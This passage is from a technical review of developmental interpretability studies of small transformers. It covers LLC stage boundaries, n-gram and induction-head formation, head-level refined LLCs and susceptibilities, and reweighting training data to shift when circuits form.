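Dividing the loss on ordinary text by the n-gram loss is meant to remove the effect of general improvement, but it does so only if both losses fall by the same proportion. If the ordinary loss falls from 5 to 3 nats and the n-gram loss falls from 4 to 2, the score rises from 1.25 to 1.5, even though both losses fell by the same amount. The score is also very sensitive to changes in the n-gram loss when that loss is low. With an ordinary loss of 4 nats, lowering the n-gram loss from 1 to 0.5 doubles the score.

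In the two-layer model, the scores for n = 3 and n = 4 began to rise quickly at the start of LM2 and reached several times the baseline value of 1. General improvement alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. During LM2, the model also got better at predicting tokens such as the later parts of "L/in/ux", "P/y/th/on", "h/on/or/able" and "f/ram/ew/ork".

These examples are again single words, because no entry in the GPT-2 vocabulary spans two words. The score therefore measures how well the model completes common words, but not how well it completes phrases such as "as well as".

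The model could also score highly without using all the preceding tokens in order. It could predict "on" in "P/y/th/on" from the current token "th" and the presence of "P" somewhere earlier, which is a skip-trigram. Changing or reordering the earlier tokens would help test this. Hoogland and colleagues say that the model may learn skip-trigrams as well as n-grams during LM2. They also saw second-layer heads attend more to the previous token, which they suspect helps with n-grams. Near the start of the stage, the heads that later become induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads.

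### The one-layer model

The one-layer model's bigram score also reached its minimum at step 900. At the same step, removing the positional embedding began to raise the model's loss noticeably, and the same n-gram scores suddenly started to improve.

None of these changes requires a second layer. Both models have embeddings and a first layer of heads of the same size, which may be why the timing is so similar.

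The LLC curves differ, however. Step 900 is the first stage boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model. In the one-layer model, the estimated LLC falls from about step 400 until step 900, and this fall is unexplained.

The fall may partly come from the estimator. The fall appears in only about six estimates, and steep gradients this early in training could have lowered them. Repeating the estimates with other sampler settings and more checkpoints would show whether the fall is robust.

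Even so, the one-layer model supports the boundary at step 900. The procedure places a boundary there in both models, and three separate behavioural measures change at the same time.

The result gives less support to the claim that LLC boundaries divide training into stages of learning. The first boundary in the one-layer model does not coincide with any reported change in behaviour. The direction of the LLC curve is also not a reliable guide to what a model is learning, because the LLC fell in one model and rose in the other as both approached the bigram table. An LLC boundary is therefore a good place to look for a change, but researchers need other measurements to determine whether the model has learned something new, and what.

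### The same order in other language models

Earlier work had already found evidence that language models learn simple statistics first. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that sees the text on both sides of a missing word), and two LSTMs (an older type of network). They measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the unigram distribution, which gives every token its overall frequency regardless of context. The predictions of all four models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while continuing to approach the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that too.

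Improving predictions alone could explain why the models first moved towards unigram frequencies, which roughly approximate the right answer, but not why they later moved away. The early phase also made some predictions worse. For a rare word such as "lollipop", predicting from frequency gives a lower probability than guessing at random, yet the models still moved towards the frequency-based prediction.

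Chang and Bergen also point out that learning unigrams brings a model closer to the bigram distribution, because the two distributions overlap. This could explain the early fall in the two-layer model's bigram score. In their data, the unigram distribution was 3.86 bits, or about 2.7 nats, away from the bigram distribution for models that read left to right. The two-layer model came within 0.3 nats of the bigram distribution. The vocabularies and texts differ, but the difference between these distances is too large for unigram learning to plausibly explain the score's minimum.

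The sequence continues beyond bigrams. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models and correlated their predictions with those of n-gram models. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, near step 1,000, and then for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in that order. The models' generated text followed a similar course. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop, and by step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first".

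Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the widest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and found the same order of peaks from n = 1 to n = 5. This order also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which do not use standard attention. This suggests that the order comes more from the task of predicting text than from the transformer. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV is limited to small models with short training runs.

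Michaelov and colleagues also found that larger models moved further from the simple statistics than smaller ones did. But even late in training, models gave frequent words higher probabilities than 5-gram statistics justified, so the early statistics still had an influence. The paper also cites evidence that bigram circuits persist in transformers throughout training, although they seem to become less effective and less distinct.

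Correlations can exaggerate how much of a bigram table a model has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits the log-probability of a token given the previous one into two terms:

$$\ln p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \ln p(x_t) + \text{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1})$$

The first term is the token's overall frequency. The second, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much more likely the token is after this particular predecessor. Frequency was the easiest of these quantities to recover from the internal activations of two models, and PMI was much harder. A model can therefore match bigram probabilities fairly well while encoding little about specific pairs.

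The timing of the phases varies far more than their order. The bigram score of the two-layer model reached its minimum after about 92 million tokens, while the GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues were closest to unigrams after about 33 million. Even within one family of models, the timing depends on how researchers measure similarity to bigrams. For Pythia, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) puts the peak correlation with bigrams and trigrams at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, whereas the loss on artificial bigram text was lowest several hundred steps earlier.

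A unigram phase might also explain the one-layer model's first boundary. At step 400, that model had processed about 41 million tokens, close to the point where the GPT-2 models were most like unigram predictors. This is only a guess, because the models are very different and the two-layer model has no boundary at that point. Hoogland and colleagues report no unigram score, but one would be easy to calculate from their saved checkpoints.

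These studies of other models did not use the LLC, and they describe a series of overlapping peaks rather than stages with sharp boundaries. In the two-layer model, stage LM2 covers both 3-grams and 4-grams with no boundary between them, although gradient-flow analyses of simplified models derive separate n-gram plateaus.

### The effect of a small vocabulary

Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary makes the bigram stage stand out, and a rough count shows why. A vocabulary of 5,000 tokens has 25 million possible pairs, while one of 50,000 has about 2.5 billion. The model processed 92 million tokens during LM1, which is 3.7 per possible pair with the smaller vocabulary but would be only one for every 27 pairs with the larger. Most possible pairs never occur in real text, so these averages aren't realistic counts, but they show how much less data there is per pair when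 the vocabulary is larger. A model would then learn the most common pairs long before the rest, and the end of bigram learning would be less distinct.

The small vocabulary also makes token pairs more informative. After "strugg", the next token is almost certainly "le" or another word ending, so a bigram table predicts it well. With the full vocabulary, "struggle" is a single token and the model has to predict the next word, which is harder to predict from the current token. The n-gram score depends on the small vocabulary even more directly, because every n-gram in its test set is a single token in the full GPT-2 vocabulary.

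The GPT-2 models of Chang and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and still matched unigrams before bigrams and longer sequences, so this order doesn't require a small vocabulary. The effect of vocabulary size on the LLC boundary at step 900 is unknown. Training the same two-layer model with several vocabulary sizes would show whether the boundary moves, becomes fainter or disappears.

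## The induction stages and the final stage

By step 6,500, the two-layer model can complete common words, but it has not yet learned to copy patterns from its context. The induction circuit, which makes this copying possible, forms during LM3 and LM4.

In a sample text from Hoogland and colleagues, the name "Dursley" appears more than once. The tokenizer has a small vocabulary and splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". Many tokens can follow "D", so memorised sequences help little in predicting such a rare name. During stages LM3 and LM4, the model got better at predicting the parts of the name in later mentions. When "D" appears again, the induction circuit can copy "urs" and then "ley" from the earlier mention.

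### Three measures of the circuit

To follow the circuit as it formed, Hoogland and colleagues used one measure of the weights and two of the attention patterns.

The K-composition score measures how strongly a second-layer head's keys read what a first-layer head writes. Call the first-layer head $h_1$ and the second-layer head $h_2$, and write $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The K-composition score is

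$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $h_1$ wrote in a single direction and the keys of $h_2$ read only that direction, the score would be 1. If they read only directions at right angles to it, the score would be 0.

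Real scores are much lower than 1, even for heads that work closely together. A head in this model can write to 32 directions. If $h_2$ read exactly those directions, all with equal strength, the score would be $1/\sqrt{32}$, or about 0.18. Two heads with randomly oriented weights in the 256-dimensional stream would score about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06. The score does not account for the layer normalisation between the heads or measure how much $h_2$ uses the information on real text.

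The previous-token score is the average attention weight that a head gives from the last token of a sequence to the token just before it. The average covers 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, each beginning with a start marker. A head that attended equally to every position would score about 0.03.

The prefix-matching score uses 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence has a token A in the first half, a token B directly after it, and A again in the second half. The score measures how much a head at the second A attends to the earlier match. Equal attention to all positions would give a score of about 0.01.

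Hoogland and colleagues describe this in their appendix as attention to the first A. An induction head attends to B instead, so an ideal one would score close to zero under that definition. The wording is probably a mistake, since the score rises in the heads they identify as induction heads.

Scores on random sequences measure what a head can do, but not how much this helps on ordinary text. The researchers measured that with the ICL score, averaged over 100,000 validation texts.

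### The order in which the circuit forms

| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| The future induction heads begin to K-compose with first-layer heads | Near the start of LM2 (step 900) |
| Previous-token scores rise in two first-layer heads | LM3 and LM4 (steps 6,500 to 17,000) |
| Prefix-matching scores rise in two second-layer heads | LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000) |
| The ICL score falls | LM4 |

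Hoogland and colleagues number layers and heads from one instead of zero, so the previous-token heads appear in their plots as 1:2 and 1:5, and the induction heads as 2:7 and 2:8.

Composition begins roughly 5,600 steps, or 570 million tokens, before LM3. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This is true of changes specific to induction, but some first-layer heads start to attend more to the previous token earlier, during LM2.

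The early composition may have been a general connection between the layers that later narrowed to the useful pairs of heads, rather than preparation for induction. At first, the future induction heads also composed with other first-layer heads. Their composition scores with those heads dropped in later stages, while they continued to compose with the previous-token heads. During LM2, the general connection could have helped the model predict common n-grams.

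The published plot covers only 9 of the 64 possible pairs of heads. It includes six heads, four of which the researchers chose because those heads later formed the circuit. Scores for all 64 pairs would show whether these four heads were already unusual at step 900, or whether most second-layer heads began to compose at that point.

Previous-token attention starts to rise before prefix matching does, as the mechanism requires. But the previous-token scores are still rising in LM4, so the boundary at step 8,500 marks when prefix matching starts, not when the previous-token heads finish forming.

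LM4 runs from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues gave for the phase change in their small models. Hoogland and colleagues report no head ablations, so the claim that induction heads caused the fall in the ICL score depends on the ablations by Olsson and colleagues in similar models.

### Why the estimated LLC falls in LM3

The estimated LLC falls by 1.57 in LM3, even though the model is improving and starting to build a new structure. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall "may be related to interaction between heads" and leave the question to later work. The model could also be simplifying in some other way, or the fall could be an estimation error.

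Their regression transformer offers a clearer precedent for simplification. Its estimated LLC fell during two late stages, while many of the weights in its final layer normalisation went to zero and its prediction came to depend on only a few directions in the residual stream. Weights that act only on the other directions then have no effect on the loss.

For example, suppose one matrix feeds into another that has 32 outputs. If the first matrix stops using one of its output directions, the 32 weights applied to that direction no longer matter. If each had contributed 1/2 to the theoretical LLC, the total would fall by 16. Hoogland and colleagues caution that the argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero, and that it may not explain the whole fall in the regression transformer.

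They report no such collapse in the language model, but previous-token heads could have a similar effect. If a head gives a position attention weight A, a small change in that position's score changes the weight in proportion to A(1 − A). This factor is 0.25 when A is 0.5 and about 0.01 when A is 0.99. So once a head attends almost entirely to the previous token, small changes in its query and key weights have little effect on the loss. However, the previous-token scores also rise in LM4, when the estimated LLC climbs by 8.62. If this mechanism caused the fall in LM3, the new induction heads must have outweighed it in LM4.

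### Specialisation in list-sorting transformers

The best evidence that interaction between heads can lower the LLC comes from *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), which studied simpler models: one-layer attention-only transformers trained to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The model receives the unsorted list and a separator, then outputs the numbers in order. At each step, its heads attend most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copy it to the output.

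Their main model has two heads and learns to sort within the first few hundred steps, while the estimated LLC rises quickly. Both heads then copy overlapping ranges of numbers, and the LLC stays roughly constant. Later, each head covers separate ranges. During this change, the LLC falls and the loss falls further, as in LM3. Urdshals and Urdshals interpret this division as a simpler solution than two heads with overlapping ranges.

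They repeated the experiment with several changes:

| Model | What the heads do | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | Divide the numbers between them | Falls |
| Two heads, no weight decay | Divide the numbers less cleanly | Falls |
| One head | Cannot divide the work | Falls slightly |
| Two heads, some neighbouring numbers swapped in the training lists | Take opposite roles: one copies numbers, the other suppresses them | Does not fall |

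The LLC can fall without weight decay, as it did in a run of the list-sorting model and in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues. But the language model was trained with weight decay, which could still have contributed to the LLC's fall in LM3 by simplifying the model.

In the other runs, a fall in the LLC and specialisation did not always occur together. The LLC fell slightly in the one-head model as new stripes appeared in the matrix that determines what the head copies, although there was no second head to share the work. With swapped numbers, the heads specialised but the LLC did not fall. At around step 5,900 in a three-head model, one head switched to suppressing what the others copied, but the LLC curve did not reflect the change.

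These comparisons are reliable only within each run, because Urdshals and Urdshals adjusted the sampler for each model. For example, the run with the swapped numbers used a step size 30 times smaller than the main model's. The sampler settings could partly explain why that run showed no fall.

Steep gradients probably did not cause the falls in the LLC. The model without weight decay could already sort by step 133, and its LLC fell between steps 1,985 and 10,066, when little loss was left to remove. The sampler's penalty was also weaker relative to the loss, with a ratio γ/(nβ) of about 0.7 for the main two-head model, compared with 4.6 for the two-layer language model. Urdshals and Urdshals also searched for settings where small adjustments did not change the estimate.

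### Testing the explanations against the one-layer language model

The estimated LLC of the one-layer language model also fell, between steps 400 and 900, so composition between layers cannot be the only cause of such falls. The model's eight heads could still have specialized in different parts of the task, as the list-sorting heads did, but Hoogland and colleagues report no attention measurements for this model.

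Estimator error is more likely here than in the list-sorting models. The loss was still falling quickly, and the penalty was three times stronger than for the two-layer model (γ = 300), which moves the estimate even further from the theoretical LLC.

Five training runs of LM3 agree, which is evidence against random noise, even though Hoogland and colleagues used fewer sampling chains for the additional runs. This agreement does not rule out a systematic effect of the gradient.

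The cause of the fall in LM3 is therefore unknown. The list-sorting results make specialisation plausible, but they don't show that it happened in the language model. The most relevant sign of specialisation is that K-composition narrows to the previous-token heads, but Hoogland and colleagues say only that this happens in "later stages", so it may not coincide with the fall.

Two experiments would help explain the fall in the LLC. The first is to re-estimate the LLC around steps 6,500 and 8,500 with a range of penalties and temperatures, and to measure the gradient at the same checkpoints. If the fall disappeared when the gradient's contribution was removed, it would not need a structural explanation. The second is to train the model with the altered attention mechanism of Olsson and colleagues, which makes previous-token heads unnecessary for induction. If forming those heads causes the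 fall, the fall during LM3 should shrink or disappear.

### The unexplained final stage

In LM5, the last two-thirds of the training run, Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the model's behaviour or structure. Yet the test loss fell by 0.34 nats, compared with 0.40 in LM4. A fall of 0.34 nats is equivalent to a rise of about 40% in the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens.

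The improvement was slower than in LM4 because LM5 is almost four times as long. Per unit of log time, the loss fell a little over half as fast, and the estimated LLC rose about an eighth as fast.

Dividing the LLC changes by nβ gives a clue to how the two stages differ. In LM4, the resulting rise matches the fall in test loss, so the sampler's noise wiped out the gains. In LM5, the rise is only 0.08 nats. If the loss on the sampling batches fell as much as the test loss, the average loss of the perturbed weights fell by about 0.26 nats, so most of the gain survived the noise. The model may have learned something that needs less precise weights, but larger weights would also make it less sensitive to noise of a fixed size.

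LM5 may not be a single stage of learning. It starts at a flat point in the LLC curve but ends only because training stopped. It could contain many improvements, such as learning rarer words, each too small to affect the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages.

Researchers can find a stage before interpreting it, but they still need a measure that can detect what changed. For LM1 to LM4, earlier work on bigrams, n-grams and induction heads had already suggested what to measure. It suggested no measures for LM5, so the researchers may have found no new structure in that stage because their measures missed it.

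Urdshals and Urdshals instead set their boundaries by looking at the attention heads as well as the curves. They note that boundaries based only on peaks and troughs would have omitted the period when both heads copied overlapping numbers. Their method can include stages that barely show in the LLC, but it requires already understanding what the heads do, which is possible for list sorting and much harder for text.

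A simpler way to start studying LM5 would be to compare individual predictions. Hoogland and colleagues use sample texts to show which tokens' logits changed most during LM1, during LM2, and over LM3 and LM4 together, but they don't do this for LM5. Comparing steps 17,000 and 50,000 in the same way, over many texts, would show which tokens account for the missing 0.34 nats.

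## Measurements of single heads and single kinds of text

The LLC of a whole model cannot show which head changed during a stage, or which kind of text the change concerned. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and three co-authors narrowed the measurement to single heads and single kinds of text, using the same two-layer model and five stages.

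### Narrowing the estimate

Split the weights into v, which belong to one head, and u, which are all the others. The weight-refined LLC keeps u at its checkpoint value u* and lets only v vary. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code, instead of the training text. With both refinements, the sampling distribution becomes

$$p(v) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell'_n(u^*, v) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v - v^*\rVert^2\right)$$

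where $\ell'_n$ is the average loss on the chosen text. The estimate is still nβ times the amount by which the sampled weights' average loss exceeds the checkpoint's, but both losses now come from that text.

The sampler takes its batches from the chosen text and discards the part of each step that would change weights outside the chosen head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 200, and ran four chains of 200 steps.

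The LLCs of single heads do not add up to the LLC of the model. If the loss is $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, its LLC is 1/2, because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. Fixing either weight prevents this cancellation, so each weight also has an LLC of 1/2 and the sum is 1. The sum can also be too low. The loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$ has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but with one weight fixed at zero the other has no effect, so each weight has an LLC of 0. The whole model's LLC can therefore fall without a fall in any single head's LLC.

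Changing the text can also bias the estimate. Weights at a minimum of the training loss are usually not at a minimum of the loss on code, so the loss on code has a nonzero gradient g there. By the slope formula given earlier, this gradient lowers the estimate by about 4.5‖g‖² at these settings. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues claim only that their values probably rank the heads correctly, not that the values are accurate.

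### How the heads differ

The heads' curves look alike early in training and then separate. Heads that do similar jobs end up with curves of similar shape.

The researchers established what each head does without using the LLC, by replacing the head's output with its average output (mean ablation). They then searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They checked each token for repeated sequences, matching brackets, skip n-grams and n-grams, in that order, and also inspected the results by hand.

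| Type | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 |
| Current-token (attends almost entirely to the current token) | 0:5 |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Bracket-matching | 0:7, 1:3, 1:5 |
| Other n-gram heads | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

The paper groups the last two types together as multigram heads. "Brackets" here also includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor". The bracket label fits some heads better than others. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, 43% for 1:3 and only 23% for 0:7.

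In the second layer, the induction and bracket-matching heads finish training with lower refined LLCs than the multigram heads, which memorise n-grams. Among the multigram heads, those with more distinct patterns have higher values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the precision the weights need, since a copying rule takes less information to specify than a long list of phrases. The pattern count is a rough measure, though, because it comes from each head's 1,000 most affected tokens and reflects how varied those tokens are more than how many phrases the head has stored.

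The curves mostly confirmed the head types. Hoogland and colleagues had already identified the previous-token and induction heads from the heads' attention patterns. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues ran clustering algorithms on the curves and chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard quality scores worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. In the second layer, all the algorithms separated the two induction heads from the rest. In the first layer, dividing the heads into two clusters grouped the n-gram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads.

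As a fairer test, the researchers trained three more models, for four seeds in total, and assigned the new heads to clusters fitted on the original run. Most were grouped with heads of the same type. In one run, however, a previous-token head was closest to the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out from the other heads.

Simpler measures also separate some of the types of head. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues calculated the trace of the Hessian for this language model, a comparison that Hoogland and colleagues had made only for the regression transformer. The trace showed the stage boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500, and it kept rising through LM5. The traces for single heads partly distinguished the types but were noisier. Ranking the heads by trace at the end of training gave much the same order as ranking them by refined LLC.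 So did ranking them by the effect of an ablation that replaces a head's output with its output on another text. The advantage of the refined LLC is mainly in the shapes of its curves over training.

### A missing LM3

In some of the four runs, the whole model's LLC did not fall between LM2 and LM4, so there was no LM3. All five runs by Hoogland and colleagues had that stage. The sampler settings may explain the difference, because the later study used a lower temperature, a penalty twice as strong and four chains instead of 20. The fall also flattened out on several other kinds of text, and on others it came between steps 5,500 and 8,000. The researchers attribute these shifts more to the new settings than to the text. Whatever the cause, the fall in LM3 is less robust than the first five runs suggested.

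The single-head curves were more consistent. In every run, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2. In runs where the whole model's LLC also falls, these heads are a likely source of the drop. This changes where to look for a cause, since the search had concentrated on the heads of the induction circuit.

### Code and the two induction heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that multigram heads would have lower values on code than on the training text, because code contains few of the phrases these heads memorise. They also expected induction heads to have higher values on code, which constantly repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions were correct. The slope problem could have contributed to the lower values but not to the higher ones, since a slope only lowers the estimate.

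The measurement on code also distinguished the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. At the end of training, they had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher value than 1:7 on code. The researchers therefore expected 1:6 to specialise in patterns common in code. As expected, removing it worsened predictions most for repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

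The heads also formed at different times. On code, the curve of 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6. The researchers checked this by removing one induction head and tracking the ICL score that the other could produce alone, and they found the same order. The single rise in the whole model's LLC curve during LM4 therefore combines at least two events.

### The multigram circuit

The refined LLC contributed most to the discovery of a second circuit. A one-layer model can learn only fairly simple n-grams and skip n-grams, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used such a model's predictions in place of real text. The resulting LLC values estimate how much of each head's information concerns these patterns. During LM3, the values began to fall in the first-layer multigram heads and rose in the second-layer heads.

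The researchers propose that the multigram heads in both layers at first memorise simple patterns separately. Around the end of LM3, the first-layer heads begin to forget some of these patterns and instead pass information to the second-layer heads, which take on more complex patterns such as nested brackets.

Three other measurements support this proposal:

- Composition between the multigram heads of the two layers fell in LM2 and rose again in LM4.
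- Some patterns moved between heads. At step 8,500, head 0:0 handled phrases such as "years ago", but by step 50,000 head 1:0 had taken them over.
- On artificial sentences with brackets, the researchers removed the first-layer multigram heads only from the input of the bracket head 1:5. By the end of training, this clearly harmed the closing of nested brackets but had little effect on single pairs.

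The last test is the strongest because it interferes with one specific connection, although it covers only one receiving head and one kind of pattern. Single brackets did depend on this connection during LM4, and the dependence faded during LM5. This is a first indication that at least part of LM5, the unexplained final stage, consists of heads dividing up their work differently.

### Susceptibilities

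A data-refined LLC requires a new sampling run for every kind of text. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, asked instead how a head's estimate would respond to a very small change in the training text. Suppose a fraction h of the text comes from a new source, such as legal documents. Write L for the loss on the original text, L′ for the loss on the new source and $\phi_C$ for the excess loss when only the weights of component C vary. The susceptibility of C is

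$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle \phi_C \rangle_h \Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\; L' - L\right)$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the sampled weights. The covariance appears because adding new text multiplies the probability of each set of weights by roughly $e^{-n\beta h(L'-L)}$. Weights that do badly on the new text become rarer, and the average of $\phi_C$ shifts accordingly. The right-hand side needs only samples from the original distribution, so one sampling run can serve for any number of sources.

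The new source can be a single token in its context, in which case L′ is the loss on that token. Suppose two equally likely disturbances of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3 nats, and the loss on the token by 0.2 and 0.8. The difference L′ − L then rises by 0.1 and 0.5, so the covariance is 0.02 and the susceptibility is −0.02. Damage to the head raises the loss on this token more than the loss on the average token. Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" the token if the susceptibility is negative and "suppresses" it if the susceptibility is positive.

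The raw sign of a susceptibility can be misleading. In this example, a token that the head does not affect would have a susceptibility of +0.01, because the overall loss still varies. Baker and colleagues therefore subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens before interpreting the sign.

The researchers calculated these values for the two-layer model on tokens from various sources, then applied PCA to each layer's values. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly reflected all heads responding together. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the two previous-token heads and the current-token head from the other heads in the first layer, and the two induction heads from the others in the second. The same types of head stood out in all four seeds. The method grouped the induction heads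 without needing a definition of one, although the researchers could recognise the group only because earlier work had identified its members.

### Embryology of a language model

A token's sixteen susceptibilities, one per head, can serve as its coordinates. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed 260,000 tokens in this space at four checkpoints. They used UMAP, which arranges points in a few dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. They published two-dimensional views of the result, with tokens coloured by pattern, such as word endings, digits or repeated pairs.

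| Step | Stage just ended | What the embedding shows |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | A long, thin body with the patterns mixed together |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Still mostly mixed, but a group of spacing tokens has separated |
| 17,500 | LM4 | A thicker body, with repeated pairs on one side and word endings on the other |
| 49,900 | LM5 | Clear bands of patterns, and the spacing tokens attached to the body as a fin |

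The thickening in LM4 comes from the induction circuit, whose heads express repeated pairs while most other heads suppress them. Among tokens that complete a repeated pair, the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The average susceptibility of these tokens had begun to rise slowly around step 2,000, which fits the early composition between the layers.

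These plots do not test the stage boundaries. Wang, Baker and colleagues chose the checkpoints to match the known stages, so any gradual change would look like a difference between stages. They also plotted the average susceptibility of each pattern throughout training, which is more useful for dating changes.

The new finding is the fin, which consists of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that follow a run of other spacing tokens. These preceding runs get longer on average towards the fin's rim, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spacing tokens, but they do not explain how. Ordering by length does not require exact counting, because a head that spreads its attention over earlier spaces would respond more strongly as spaces made up more of the context. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had found that head 0:0 behaved this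 way at step 8,500.

In LM5, the fin joins the body at its second end, next to the newlines. This is another change in a stage where Hoogland and colleagues found none. Its importance is unclear because nobody has measured how much of the fall in loss during LM5 comes from spacing tokens.

The bands and the fin appear with all four seeds, although the heads responsible for them differ. The fin's development varies more. Spacing tokens separated from the body in only two of the four runs, so the separation and later reattachment are not a general feature of LM5.

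Wang, Baker and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours that UMAP uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed anything that did not appear in every version. Changing the minimum distance between points made little difference. But the fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which explain 98.4% of the variance, so it must depend on the remaining 1.6%. Sampling noise from only four short chains could easily affect that remainder. The agreement between seeds is the best evidence that the fin is not noise. The fin may also be prominent because the tokenizer produces many separate space tokens.

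Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the same approach to a larger model, Pythia-14M, and found that it responds to hundreds of distinct patterns in text. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, report that about half of the clusters matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in Pythia-70M.

### When the data matter

If susceptibilities show which text a circuit depends on, changing that text should change when the circuit forms. Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues study this timing in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They measure how much one training example influences the loss on another, using minus the covariance of the two losses over sampled weights.

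Suppose the posterior is moving from an old solution to a new one, and their losses differ by 1 nat on one example and 0.5 nats on another. When a fraction π of the posterior is on the new solution, the move contributes π(1 − π) × 0.5 to the covariance. This is 0.125 when π is 0.5, but only about 0.005 when π is 0.01 or 0.99. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, and it may change sign.

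Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a small linear network that learned to classify animals and plants. Training on "dog" helped the network classify "sparrow" early on, since both are animals, but made this harder later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Briefly removing an example did the most damage when that example's measured influence peaked.

The evidence from language models is less clear-cut. In Pythia, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns began to grow after about 128 steps and peaked around step 30,000. This slow rise seems to track the strength of the induction circuit more than it marks a transition. In a small language model that Lee and colleagues trained, the influence rose sharply as the circuit formed. They then gave repeated patterns more weight during different periods of training. The extra weight sped up the development of induction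 heads significantly more when it began as the circuit started to form than when it began earlier.

### Changing the data to move a stage

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to choose the change in the data. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each head and a column for each token. A small change dh in the weights of the tokens then changes the heads' expected excess losses by dμ = χ dh. To reach a chosen dμ with the smallest possible change in the data, they calculate

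$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. For the induction circuit, the answer is to reweight tokens along the second principal component.

Wang and Murfet scored the training tokens with the original two-layer model, then trained new models of the same design from scratch. Tokens that scored below −2 on this component, which are mostly repeated patterns, counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual in the loss. Tokens with positive scores kept their normal weight, and the rest received weights in between. They trained four models for each setting.

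With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads changed similarly. Removing repeated patterns also had side effects, including on the susceptibilities for numbers and parts of words.

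Changing the data therefore shifts the main event of LM4 in the expected direction. But training lasted only about 20,000 steps, so a circuit delayed until step 40,000 would appear to have been prevented. The measurements also cover only the heads, not the stage boundaries. Estimating the LLC throughout these runs would show whether the boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 move with the heads, and whether LM3 and LM4 disappear when the heads do not form.

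The result is also unsurprising, since a model is unlikely to learn to copy repeated patterns when predicting them doesn't lower its training loss. To show that susceptibilities add something, one would need to compare this result with the effect of reweighting the same number of tokens by a simple rule, such as whether they complete a repeated pair.

In two cruder experiments, Wang and Murfet altered the text by hand. When they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, the spacing fin did not form. A similar fin appeared for brackets when they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50. They measured this new fin on the altered text, so running the original model on the same text would show how much of the fin depends on training with the altered text.

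### Raising the LLC of one solution

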